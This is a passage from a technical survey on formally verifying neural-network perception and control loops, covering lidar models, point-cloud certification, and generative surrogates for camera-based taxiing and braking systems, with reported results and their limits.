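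The aircraft can partly check in flight whether the geometry describes what its camera sees. Santa Cruz and colleagues propose an object detector that generates images for many poses around the estimated pose and accepts the estimate only if one of these images matches the camera's closely enough. If fog or glare hides the markings, no generated image should match, and the aircraft can abandon the landing. Their bound allows for a limited number of wrong pixels, but not for a large obstruction or a change in lighting across the whole image. With a noisy camera, the check is also reliable only if nothing else in view looks too much like the markings.

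City driving is much less suited to geometric modeling. Lane markings have standard dimensions, but parked cars hide them and traffic wears them away. The objects a car most needs to avoid, such as pedestrians, have no fixed shape to put into the equations.

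## Is lidar easier to verify than a camera?

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It is much less affected by shadows and worn paint, which geometric camera models leave out, because it supplies its own light. The simplest kind scans in a horizontal plane and returns a list of distances, one for each direction. If a pulse meets nothing within range, the lidar returns its maximum range for that direction.

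In an environment with known walls, geometry gives the ideal value of every number in a lidar reading. A camera model needs the colour and brightness of each surface as well as its position. Mitra and colleagues also consider it practical to predict a lidar's reading one step ahead, but expect this to be much harder for camera images.

### One ray in a corridor

Suppose a small car drives along a straight corridor at a distance d from the right-hand wall. Its heading θ is zero when it drives parallel to the wall and positive when it points to the left. One ray points α degrees to the right of the car's nose, so it meets the wall at an angle of α − θ. Its length is:

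reading = d / sin(α − θ)

With d = 0.75 m, three rays give these readings in metres:

| Direction of ray | Heading −1° | Heading 0° | Heading 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° to the right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60° to the right | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10° to the right | 3.93 | 4.32 | 4.79 |

The reading is proportional to d when the heading is fixed, but it depends nonlinearly on the heading. A small uncertainty in the heading causes a large uncertainty in the readings of rays that run almost parallel to the wall. The formula also changes when a ray moves from one wall to another. At the inside corner of a turn, the reading jumps as the ray passes the corner and hits a wall further away.

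### Regions where each ray hits the same wall

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, avoid the curved part of the formula by fixing the heading. Their robot moves among obstacles with straight sides while its lidar always points the same way, as on a drone that never turns. The method has four steps:

1. It draws a line backwards along every ray direction from every corner in the scene, until the line meets an obstacle. These lines mark where a ray switches from one wall to another.
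2. The lines divide the workspace into regions. Within a region, each ray always hits the same wall, so its reading is an affine function of the robot's position: a constant plus fixed multiples of the two coordinates.
3. For each pair of regions, a solver checks whether the network could move the robot from the first to the second in one step.
4. The method marks every region that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then every region that can lead to an unsafe one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The robot is safe for unlimited time if it starts in any of the remaining regions.

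An affine function fits exactly into the equations of a ReLU network, so the lidar model adds no approximation. Computing the regions is also fast, taking 87 seconds for 142,487 regions in a scene with 12 corners and a lidar with 298 rays.

Analysing the network takes much longer. Before the third step, the solver computes which combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur in each region. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, this took between 54 and 216 seconds for each of eight regions. At the average rate, analysing 142,487 regions one after another would take about 205 days, although smaller regions tend to have fewer combinations. Sun and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and left accounting for errors in the lidar readings to future work.

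### A racing car with 21 rays

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, allow the heading to vary and test the result on a real vehicle. Their one-tenth-scale car drives at up to 2.4 m/s through corridors with right-angle turns. A neural network reads the lidar distances ten times a second and sets a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees, without first estimating the car's position.

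Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 controllers by trial and error in simulation, using the learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. Each controller has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and uses only 21, 41 or 61 of the 1,081 rays from the car's lidar. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm wide interval in the middle of a corridor and drives for seven seconds, which takes it round the first corner. The car must never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

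| Rays | Learning algorithm | Controllers | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | DDPG | 6 | 2 |
| 21 | TD3 | 6 | 5 |
| 41 | TD3 | 2 | 1, apart from 2 of 100 pieces of the starting interval |
| 61 | TD3 | 2 | 0 |

Verification can be slow even with an exact sensor formula. The verifier Verisig analysed the starting interval in pieces 2 to 5 mm wide, and each piece took between one and just over three hours on average. Only about a tenth of that time was spent on the network, and most was spent on the car's motion and the ray equations. Whenever the car's position was uncertain enough for a ray to hit either of two walls, Verisig had to analyse both cases separately.

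Reducing the scan to 21 rays also leaves gaps of 11.5 degrees, or about 60 cm at a distance of 3 m. These gaps matter little between long, flat walls, but a narrow obstacle could fit between two rays. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same problem for a robot with seven rays 30 degrees apart.

### When a wall disappears

Ivanov and colleagues first covered most of the corridor's reflective surfaces and drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 controllers that use 21 rays. They also drove it ten times with each controller in the unmodified corridor. Grouping their results by whether Verisig had finished the proof gives:

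| | Runs in each setting | Safe with surfaces covered | Safe with surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven verified controllers | 70 | 64 (91%) | 47 (67%) |
| Five other controllers | 50 | 45 (90%) | 29 (58%) |

With the surfaces covered, the five controllers without a proof did as well as the verified ones, although Ivanov and colleagues see a strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour. Verisig had crashed or failed to finish on these five, so they may also be safe in the model. With the surfaces uncovered, one verified controller completed none of its ten runs and another completed only two.

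The crashes came from missing returns. A shiny surface can reflect a pulse away from the lidar, which then reports its maximum range, as if there were no wall. In the corridor example, the ray at 60 degrees would read 5 m instead of 0.87 m. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses small random errors on each ray, which are a poor model of such a jump.

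The fault is easy to reproduce in simulation. Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the corner, and four controllers then completed 24 to 83 per cent of their runs safely. They couldn't train a controller that handled these faults. Verifying one would also be difficult, because there are 20,349 ways to choose five missing rays out of 21, and the missing rays could change at every step.

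### Adding the faults to the ideal model

Knowing where rays are likely to go missing reduces the number of cases a verifier has to consider. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ideal model and adds a second model, learned from data, for the real sensor's errors, treating two kinds of error differently.

Benign noise, such as blur or a change in contrast, changes slowly as the vehicle moves. A small generative network can learn to add these effects to an ideal image. Waite and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill using 20×30-pixel images. They proved that the car reaches the top for every level of blur and contrast in the ranges they chose.

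Waite and colleagues call noise adversarial if it is large and changes abruptly, even when there is no attacker. Missing lidar returns are an example. A neural network's output is continuous, so a generative network that changes a reading from 0.87 m to 5 m at some positions must produce every distance in between at others. The verifier would then have to consider readings that never occur. Waite and colleagues instead train a classifier that takes the car's position, heading and ideal scan and predicts which rays go missing. Their model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others unchanged.

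The training data came from 115 recorded runs of Ivanov and colleagues' car. The recordings didn't include the car's position, so Waite and colleagues estimated it from the scans. They marked a ray as faulty if it differed from the ideal reading by more than a threshold. They also trained a small network, the denoiser, to turn a faulty scan into an approximately ideal one before it reaches the controller.

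Waite and colleagues proved that, with the classifier and denoiser in the loop, one of the 21-ray controllers takes the first corner safely from anywhere in the 20 cm interval. The proof needed 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 years of computing if run one after another.

The proof depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the evidence for that is limited. The classifier got every ray right in 87 per cent of scans, but it had trained on those same scans because Waite and colleagues had too little data for a separate test set. They therefore compared crashes in simulation with crashes on the real car, both without the denoiser. Across all 12 controllers, the average share of safe runs was 72 per cent in simulation and 63 per cent in reality. The controller in the proof had similar results in both, at 92 and 90 per cent, but another had 88 per cent in simulation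 and only 40 per cent in reality. Each controller had only about ten real runs, so some of this difference could be chance.

The classifier also assigns one fixed pattern of faults to each position and heading, but a real surface may reflect a pulse away on one run and not on the next. Waite and colleagues left an experiment with the real car to future work, so nobody has shown that the denoiser prevents crashes outside the model.

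Later closed-loop studies of this kind of car have still used only 21 rays. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the track into segments and analyses each separately, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the sensor model with statistical bounds on the perception error. Other recent work uses lidar in closed loops without proving the network correct. For example, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes networks that predict from lidar how safe a robot's situation is, but their outputs only approximate a reachability analysis.

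### Dense point clouds

Lidars on full-size cars usually scan in three dimensions and return a point cloud, a list of the positions where laser pulses hit something. A point cloud can contain more than 100,000 points. Most research on verifying the networks that process point clouds concerns whether a network still recognises a single object after a small change.

Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) built the first such verifier in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* and applied it to PointNet. PointNet passes every point through the same small network to compute a list of features, then keeps the highest value of each feature across all points, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the points.

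The geometry is again the easy part. If an object turns by up to 3 degrees, a point 1 m from the axis moves along an arc that differs from a straight line by at most 1.4 mm, so linear bounds on its position are very tight. The difficulty is the step that keeps the highest value. When many points have overlapping intervals for a feature, the verifier can't tell which of them is highest, and its bounds become loose. Lorenz and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing points in groups of up to ten, but larger clouds remain harder:

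| Points per object | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share proved for turns of up to 3° | 97.5% | 93.5% | 66.7% | 37.1% |

Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces lets the verifier prove results for many more objects. With 64 points and pieces of 2 degrees, it proved that the network's answer stayed correct for 95.7 per cent of correctly classified objects under turns of up to 60 degrees. Training a network for provability can also help. With 2,048 points per object, the verifier proved 94.9 per cent of such a network's correct answers when each point could move by about 1 per cent of the object's size. However, that network classified only 77.4 per cent of objects correctly, compared with about 86 per cent for ordinary training on smaller clouds.

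These tests rotate a fixed set of points from a complete object, but when a car drives past a parked van, the lidar pulses hit different points on the van, one side hides another, and the number of points falls with distance. Predicting the new scan requires knowing the van's exact shape and the shapes of everything else nearby. Dense lidar in traffic is therefore hard to verify for the same two reasons as a camera: nobody can define all the valid inputs, and the networks are large.

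Newer tools mainly improve the analysis of the network. *3DVerifier* (2022) handles the complete PointNet, including the multiplication layers that Lorenz and colleagues had to leave out, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tightens the bounds on the highest value that max pooling selects. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses a majority vote over classifications of different parts of the cloud. All three deal with single objects. No published proof appears to cover a closed loop in which a large network processes dense point clouds.

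### Leaving the network out of the safety check

For full-size vehicles, a more promising use of lidar is to detect obstacles with a handwritten algorithm that engineers can analyse. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) derive strict bounds for an existing algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground. They note that nobody had managed such an analysis for neural perception.

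The resulting guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is that the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. The algorithm detects every obstacle at least 0.5 m tall within 40 m. The car in the earlier braking example, which brakes at 7.93 m/s², can stop within that distance from about 25 m/s if it reacts immediately.

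The condition thus gives a maximum safe speed. Below that speed, a learned system can drive the car, and the handwritten detector overrides it if it misses an obstacle in the car's path. Avoiding such obstacles therefore doesn't require a proof about the learned system.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) acknowledges that its guarantee covers the separation of obstacles from the ground, but not the features that reduce false alarms or draw boundaries around individual obstacles. A car could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still brake for things that aren't there. The geometric condition assumes that the lidar pulses return to the sensor, so the handwritten detector could also miss an obstacle that reflects them away.

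## How does a generative model stand in for the camera?

When nobody can write down a formula for h, a neural network can learn an approximate one from example images. Katz and colleagues trained a network to produce a picture of the runway from the taxiing aircraft's state and two extra numbers. They then replaced the camera with this network and verified the resulting loop. A generative model used this way is called a surrogate. The extra numbers are its latent variables, and changing them gives different pictures of the same state.

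The surrogate defines which images are valid, which a real camera does not do. Cai and colleagues' requirement about the car five metres ahead becomes a requirement about every image that one particular generator can produce for that distance. That set is precise because the generator is a known function whose inputs have known ranges.

The surrogate also reduces the number of input dimensions. If its output goes straight into the controller, the two networks form a single network with four inputs (the crosstrack position, the heading error and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels. Halving the range of each input once gives 16 pieces, while doing the same for each pixel gives a 39-digit number of pieces.

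### Training a generator

The surrogate is one half of a conditional generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, which look like noise at first. The discriminator receives an image together with a state and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real one taken in that state. Training alternates between the two. One update changes the discriminator's weights to reduce

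−log D(real image, state) − log(1 − D(generated image, state))

which raises D for real images and lowers it for generated ones. The next update changes the generator's weights to raise D for its own images. Over many rounds the generated images become harder to tell from real ones. Because the discriminator also receives the state, a sharp picture of the runway from the wrong position gets a low score too. Verification needs only the generator.

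A simpler method would be to train a network to predict the image from the state by minimising the average error. The early public code by Katz and colleagues includes such a network as a baseline. The weakness of this method is that it averages over all the images of a state. Suppose a centre-line dash covers a pixel in a third of the images taken in one state, making it white (1) in those and black (0) in the rest. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is a grey of 0.33, which the camera never records there. A generator with latent variables can produce white for some latent values and black for others, but its output is continuous, so some greys remain.

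### From simulator images to a small network

The generative model was trained on 10,000 simulator images taken at random positions along 200 metres of one runway, a stretch that the code describes as clean. Each image was labelled with its crosstrack position, heading error and distance along the runway. The generator receives only the first two, so the latent variables have to account for the distance and anything else that varies. The perception network was trained on a broader set of 51,463 images from snaking runs down the whole runway.

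Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional generator, a type that suits images but is hard to verify. Akinwande and colleagues report that this generator has 2.76 million parameters. Katz and colleagues then distilled it by training a smaller network to reproduce its output for the same inputs. The smaller network has four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each and about 232,000 parameters.

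Distillation seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Akinwande and colleagues compared both generators with simulator images and found a typical pixel error of about 0.041 for each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The comparison may overstate the small generator's accuracy, because its training data included the test images. Akinwande and colleagues also had to retrain the large generator because its weights were not public.

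The verifier analyses the small, distilled generator, so the proof doesn't require a bound on how much it differs from the large one. Errors in distillation make the images less realistic but leave the analysis sound.

Joining the generator to the perception network removes the pixels from the calculation. The generator's last layer computes the 128 pixels as weighted sums, and the perception network's first layer takes weighted sums of those pixels, so a single matrix can replace both steps. Cai and colleagues count eight layers in the joined network, which is consistent with this merger: four layers of 256 ReLUs from the generator, three layers of 16, 8 and 8 ReLUs from the perception network, and an output layer for the two estimates. Only 32 of the 1,056 ReLUs belong to the perception network, whose safety is in question.

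### Bounds on the steering command

Katz and colleagues divided the states into the grid of 16,384 cells described earlier. That number seems to come from the size limits in their early code, which allows cells up to 0.2 m and 0.5 degrees wide. Each variable's range must be halved seven times to get below its limit, which gives 128 intervals per variable.

For each cell, a verifier finds the lowest and highest steering commands that the joined network can produce. It searches over all positions and headings in the cell and over the full range of both latent variables, from −0.8 to 0.8. The early code uses the exact encoding of the network as an optimisation problem. It solves 32,768 such problems to find both bounds for every cell, but each problem has only four inputs.

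Mitra and colleagues list this method's environment as stochastic but its guarantee as non-probabilistic. Training draws the latent variables at random, but the verifier has to allow for every value in their range, including rare ones.

### One cell worked by hand

With bounds on the command, the verifier can work out where the aircraft may be one second later. Over the angles that matter here, sine and tangent both increase, so the lowest inputs give the lowest results:

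lowest next p = lowest p + v Δt sin(lowest θ)

lowest next θ = lowest θ + (v/L) Δt tan(lowest φ)

The highest inputs give the highest values in the same way. The command stays fixed for a second, so the verifier applies these equations 20 times with the same bounds on φ.

Take the cell with p from 4.98 to 5.16 m and θ from 9.84 to 10.31 degrees, and suppose that the verifier has found commands between −9 and −7 degrees. In the first step, the lowest position rises by 0.25 × sin 9.84° = 0.04 m. The lowest heading falls by 0.05 × tan 9° = 0.0079 radians, or 0.45 degrees. Repeating the calculation gives:

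| Time | Crosstrack position p | Heading error θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.98 to 5.16 m | 9.84° to 10.31° |
| 0.05 s | 5.03 to 5.20 m | 9.39° to 9.96° |
| 0.5 s | 5.32 to 5.54 m | 5.31° to 6.79° |
| 1 s | 5.47 to 5.76 m | 0.77° to 3.28° |

The last box touches three position intervals and six heading intervals of the grid, so the cell has 18 possible successor cells. Cai and colleagues also found 18 successors for an example cell using this method. If the controller knew the state exactly, the commands would lie between −8.35 and −8.02 degrees, and the same calculation would give six successors.

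Some of the 18 cells are included only because of rounding. All 18 together cover almost twice the area of the box, and the next step has to start from all of them. Cai and colleagues later reduced this excess by analysing several steps at once.

### Where the aircraft can get to

The verifier needs to compute the successors of each cell only once, and can then answer two questions by looking them up. The first is where the aircraft can get to. Let R₀ be the cells that touch the starting set. Then:

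R at step k+1 = all successors of cells in R at step k

Once a step returns the same cells as the one before, the result holds for unlimited time.

The other question is from which cells the aircraft may leave the runway, and for this the verifier works backwards. U₀ contains every cell with a state more than 10 m from the centre line. Then:

U at step k+1 = U at step k, plus every cell with a successor in U at step k

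The cell worked by hand is added to U as soon as one of its 18 successors is in U. A successor box that extends beyond the grid must also count as unsafe, because the proof wouldn't otherwise cover states outside the grid. U can only grow and the grid is finite, so the recursion must stop. If the surrogate system starts in a cell that is still outside U at that point, it can't be off the runway at any later update of the command, however long it taxis.

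### What Katz and colleagues proved

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts at any crosstrack position on it with a reasonably small heading error. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft is near the edges and points outwards.

Some of the inconclusive cells could not be shown to be safe even with better bounds. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9 m from the centre line and points 20 degrees outwards crosses the edge within a second. At 15 degrees it turns back at about 9.8 m, which leaves only 20 cm for perception errors and over-approximation.

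In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) re-implemented the analysis and found about 90 per cent of the cells safe. This result is weaker than a second proof because they took their bounds on the command from linear models fitted to the network, plus a margin for error, and existing network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute these bounds for about 80 per cent of the cells. They also point out that the original proof assumes exactly one command per second. With more frequent commands, the method must analyse more steps in the same period, so the excess builds up faster.

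In the second result, the reachable set starts with all positions within 10 m and all headings within 10 degrees, then shrinks towards the centre line and eventually stops changing. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that this takes 20 seconds in both the original analysis and their own version, and it took 22 seconds in Cai and colleagues' rerun. The exact time depends on how each implementation bounds the network and the motion.

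This starting set includes aircraft at the edge that point outwards, so they leave the runway. With perfect estimates, they drift no further than about 10.4 m before they come back. The convergence proof allows this because the grid extends to 11 m, so it doesn't replace the proof about staying on the runway.

The final set in Cai and colleagues' rerun has 661 cells, about 4 per cent of the grid. If the controller knew the state exactly, an aircraft starting 10 m from the centre line and parallel to it would be about 3 cm from the line after 20 seconds, much less than the width of one cell. Most of the 661 cells therefore come from variation in the generated images, the perception network's errors and the over-approximation.

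Testing had already suggested that the aircraft converges. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations with an earlier steering rule, from random starts within 5 m and 20 degrees, under four cloud conditions and at different times of day. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than 1.02 m from the centre line. The proof covers every starting state in its range and every sequence of generated images, including those that random testing would probably miss. However, the tests covered more kinds of weather and light than the generator's training data.

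### Every generated image and no others

The guarantee covers all generated images because the bounds hold for the whole range of the latent variables. For any state in a cell and any latent values in the range, the image leads to a command within that cell's bounds, so the state one second later lies in one of the successor cells. The same argument applies to that cell with new latent values, which need not resemble the previous ones.

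The proof fails for an image that the generator can't produce, because nothing limits the command that results from that image. If no training image shows a puddle, the generator probably can't produce an image of one, and the proof doesn't apply when a puddle appears in the camera image.

Strictly speaking, the proof doesn't cover the 10,000 training images. The generator has four inputs, so its outputs lie on an at most four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values, and a camera image will almost never lie exactly on that surface. A small difference in the image usually changes the command only slightly, but the proof doesn't bound that change. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variety in the simulator images their generator reproduces, which is evidence about its fidelity but not part of the proof.

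### What the latent variables stand for

The range from −0.8 to 0.8 has no physical meaning, so nobody can say which positions of the dashes or shades of tarmac it includes. A wider range might add realistic images or images that no camera would record, and either would loosen the bounds on the command.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) leave out the latent variables, so their surrogate produces exactly one image per state. They train it to reduce two kinds of error. The first is the difference between the generated and real pixels, with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller most. They find these pixels by covering small patches of the image and recording how much the command changes. The second is the difference between the controller's commands for the two images.

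On a simulated braking car and three simple control tasks, Geng and colleagues obtained bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an adversarial generator. Some of this improvement is expected, because the verifier no longer has to consider variation between images of the same state. Ignoring this variation is reasonable for a simple simulation in which each state has only one image, but on the runway it would leave out the changing view of the centre-line dashes.

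Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them a physical meaning. In their surrogate for colour images of the braking scene, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, and each training image is labelled with the true value. A proof over that range covers a condition an engineer can recognise and measure, as far as the surrogate renders it correctly. But this method needs labelled data for every condition, which is easy to get from a simulator and much harder to collect for dirt, reflections or worn paint on a real runway.

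## How large a camera-based system can be verified this way?

The taxiing proof used images of 128 grey pixels. Cai and colleagues tried a slightly tighter version of the same method on the braking car, with images of 32×32 pixels. The method could not prove any state safe, even with the obstacle 60 m away and the car almost at rest. The larger network was part of the problem, but the method also added unnecessary states to the reachable set at every step. Later work has removed many of these states.

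### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues divide the excess into two parts. The first, one-step error, arises within a single control period because the verifier treats the state and the command as independent and then encloses the result in a box. This can make a shrinking set appear to grow. For example, if a state x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller adds −x/2 to it, the next state lies between 0 and 0.5, but a verifier that bounds the command separately calculates a range of −0.5 to 1.

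Multi-step error arises between control periods, when the verifier rounds the box up to whole grid cells.

This rounding explains the failure on the braking car. In the cell with distances from 59.4 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even without a braking command, so it stops within 3 cm. In the first 0.05 s step it moves up to 1.5 cm, which is enough to reach the next cell, with distances from 58.8 to 59.4 m. Its speed may fall by only 0.13 m/s in that step, less than the 0.3 m/s a cell spans, so some states stay in the same speed range. The verifier then has to start the next step from the whole neighbouring cell, and the same thing happens again. After about 100 steps, or 5 seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

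### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by analysing the network and the motion together, a method they call composition. The braking equations are linear, so they can serve as one more layer of the network, and the verifier bounds the next state directly. In the example with x, the verifier would work with x/2 from the start.

This failed for the taxiing aircraft, whose equations contain a tangent. The verifier's first, loose bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, a verifier that divides the inputs into regions where each ReLU's input has a constant sign. In each region the command is an affine function of the state and the latent variables, so the analysis keeps track of which states lead to which commands. It replaces the nonlinear parts of the dynamics with linear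 approximations and a margin for error. The method is precise but only works for ReLU networks of moderate size.

Unrolling reduces multi-step error. It joins several control periods into one large network, with a copy of the generator, controller and dynamics for each period, and rounds the result to cells only at the end. Each period needs its own latent variables, so for three periods of the braking car, the joined network has 14 inputs: two state variables and twelve latent variables.

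The taxiing results show the effect of each remedy:

| | Original method | Composition | Composition, two periods unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after 1 s | 18 | 13 | – |
| Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final reachable set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Computing time | – | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

Unrolling a second period multiplied the computing time by 77. The tighter sets matter most when the safety margin is small. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the unrolled analysis could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed, but composition alone was enough.

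### Why slower control was easier to verify

For the braking car at 20 Hz, the analysis proved none of the 10,000 cells safe when it unrolled one period, 384 when it unrolled two and 2,669 when it unrolled three. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling further would have made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

Cai and colleagues then made the controller act less often. This slightly worsened its driving but made many more cells provable:

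| Control rate | Proved, one period | Proved, two periods | Proved, three periods | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |

The rates follow the paper's main text, because its appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz.

The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. With 0.1 s between roundings, 390 cells are proved at 10 Hz (one period) and 384 at 20 Hz (two periods). With 0.2 s, 2,859 are proved at 5 Hz (one period) and 2,892 at 10 Hz (two periods). Each rounding can add up to 0.6 m to the distance the car appears to have travelled. This is equivalent to up to 12 m/s of extra speed with 20 roundings a second, but at most 2 m/s with one rounding every 0.3 s.

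ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same pattern for the taxiing aircraft. The share of cells they found safe was 90 per cent at 1 Hz, 89 per cent at 2 Hz, 76 per cent at 10 Hz and zero at 100 Hz. They then applied their linear models of the network to a controller that acts continuously, so that the time between roundings doesn't depend on the control rate, and found 84 per cent of cells safe. Like the 1 Hz result, this isn't a proof, because verifiers refuted a few of the error margins and couldn't settle most of the others, even with up to 12 hours per query.

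### Splitting cells by their effect on the controller

Smaller cells reduce both kinds of error, but halving a cell along each of four variables produces 16 pieces that each need analysis. Geng and colleagues therefore choose which cells to cut and in which direction. They follow each starting cell separately for 20 steps, without rounding to a grid.

A cell may remain undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe starting states. No bound can settle such a cell, however tight, so Geng and colleagues estimate from 1,000 simulations where the boundary runs and cut across it. If the bounds are merely too loose, they choose the cut as follows:

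1. They halve the cell along one variable and simulate a run from the centre of each half.
2. They add up the differences between the commands in the two runs over all 20 steps.
3. They repeat this for the other variables and cut along the one with the largest total.

The simulations only guide the cutting. Every verdict comes from sound bounds on the surrogate system, so a poor guess slows the verification but cannot produce a false proof.

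The method helped most on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but a single image shows only the position and the angle. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees of upright. The cart's speed has little direct effect on this, but it determines where the cart appears in later images and so affects later commands. One alternative rule, which always cut along the variable that most affected the safety margin, made only 6 per cent of its cuts along the cart's speed and left 63 per cent of the starting set undecided. Geng and colleagues' rule made 34 per cent of its cuts along the cart's speed. With the same 800 seconds of computing, it left 8.18 per cent undecided, compared with 21.88 per cent when every cut halved all four variables.

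On a braking car with four varying quantities (distance, speed and two brake constants), the rule still left 55.55 per cent undecided, while halving all four left 80.55 per cent. On two problems with only two variables, the rule did about as well as the best alternative.

Cutting also can't make up for a weak method of bounding the network. Plain interval arithmetic made 132,689 attempts on CartPole in the 800 seconds but decided none of the starting set. For starting boxes a tenth as wide as the full set, Geng and colleagues attributed between 83 and 96 per cent of the excess to the generator and the image-reading controller, and the rest to the motion. For boxes a hundredth as wide, the two networks' share was between 36 and 62 per cent.

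### Deciding all 10,000 braking cells

Akinwande and colleagues returned to the 20 Hz braking car, using the grey-image generator that Cai and colleagues had released. They apply a series of analyses to each cell until one of them decides it:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values. A single collision marks the whole cell as unsafe.
2. Forward analysis follows the cell's reachable set step by step. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero before the lowest possible distance does. If the result is inconclusive, the procedure tightens the bounds and splits the cell, usually into at most 36 pieces.
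3. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps, as Cai and colleagues did.
4. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which earlier states could lead to it.

Much of this comes from work on loops without a camera. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compute linear bounds for the motion as well as the network, so that one verifier can handle both over many steps. They tighten the bounds by splitting either the range of a state variable or a ReLU whose input could have either sign. To split a ReLU, the verifier analyses the system once with the ReLU on and once with it off, and the system must be safe in both cases.

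*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. It distinguishes states that may reach a given set from states that must reach it. To rule out a collision, the verifier over-approximates the set of states that may lead to one, so that it misses none. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it uses only states that must reach the goal, so it can omit some of these but cannot include any others.

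Combining forward and backward analysis means the verifier does not have to follow a growing forward set to the end of the run. Suppose forward analysis shows that after two seconds the car is at least 15 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 8 m/s. If backward analysis shows that a car at such speeds can collide only from less than 13 m away, the cell is safe.

This procedure decided every cell of the grey version. Akinwande and colleagues also applied it to a colour version, with their own generator:

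| | Grey images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, by tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Backward analysis supplied 58 per cent of the safety proofs for grey images and 90 per cent of those for colour images. Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why. One likely reason is that their forward analysis doesn't round to grid cells between steps, so it avoids much of the error that unrolling was meant to reduce.

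Computing time varied widely between cells, and the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. The software computes the bounds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that the results are sound against its rounding errors.

### How many of these proofs needed the camera?

The equations of motion alone determine the verdict for many of the braking cells. At 2.53 m/s², the slowest deceleration in the model, a car with speed v needs about v²/5.06 metres to stop. It therefore stops short of the obstacle from every state in about 3,780 cells, whatever the images look like. Another 3,310 or so contain at least one state from which even full braking can't prevent a collision. The controller and its camera affect the verdict only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

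Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe in the grey version, almost exactly the number that are safe without any braking command. Akinwande and colleagues don't discuss this match, but it suggests that most of these proofs needed little information about the images. The earlier rounding weakened Cai and colleagues' analysis of three periods at 20 Hz so much that it proved fewer cells safe than a calculation with no braking commands does. In the colour version, more than 400 of the backward proofs must have depended on the commands.

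The grey result is still substantial, because it classifies all the cells where the camera matters, roughly 2,760 as safe and 150 as unsafe. The overall figure of 82 per cent makes the colour result look more complete than it is. The procedure has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. If they all lie where the camera matters, about 60 per cent of that region is undecided. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that deciding every colour cell would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

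### The cost of attention layers

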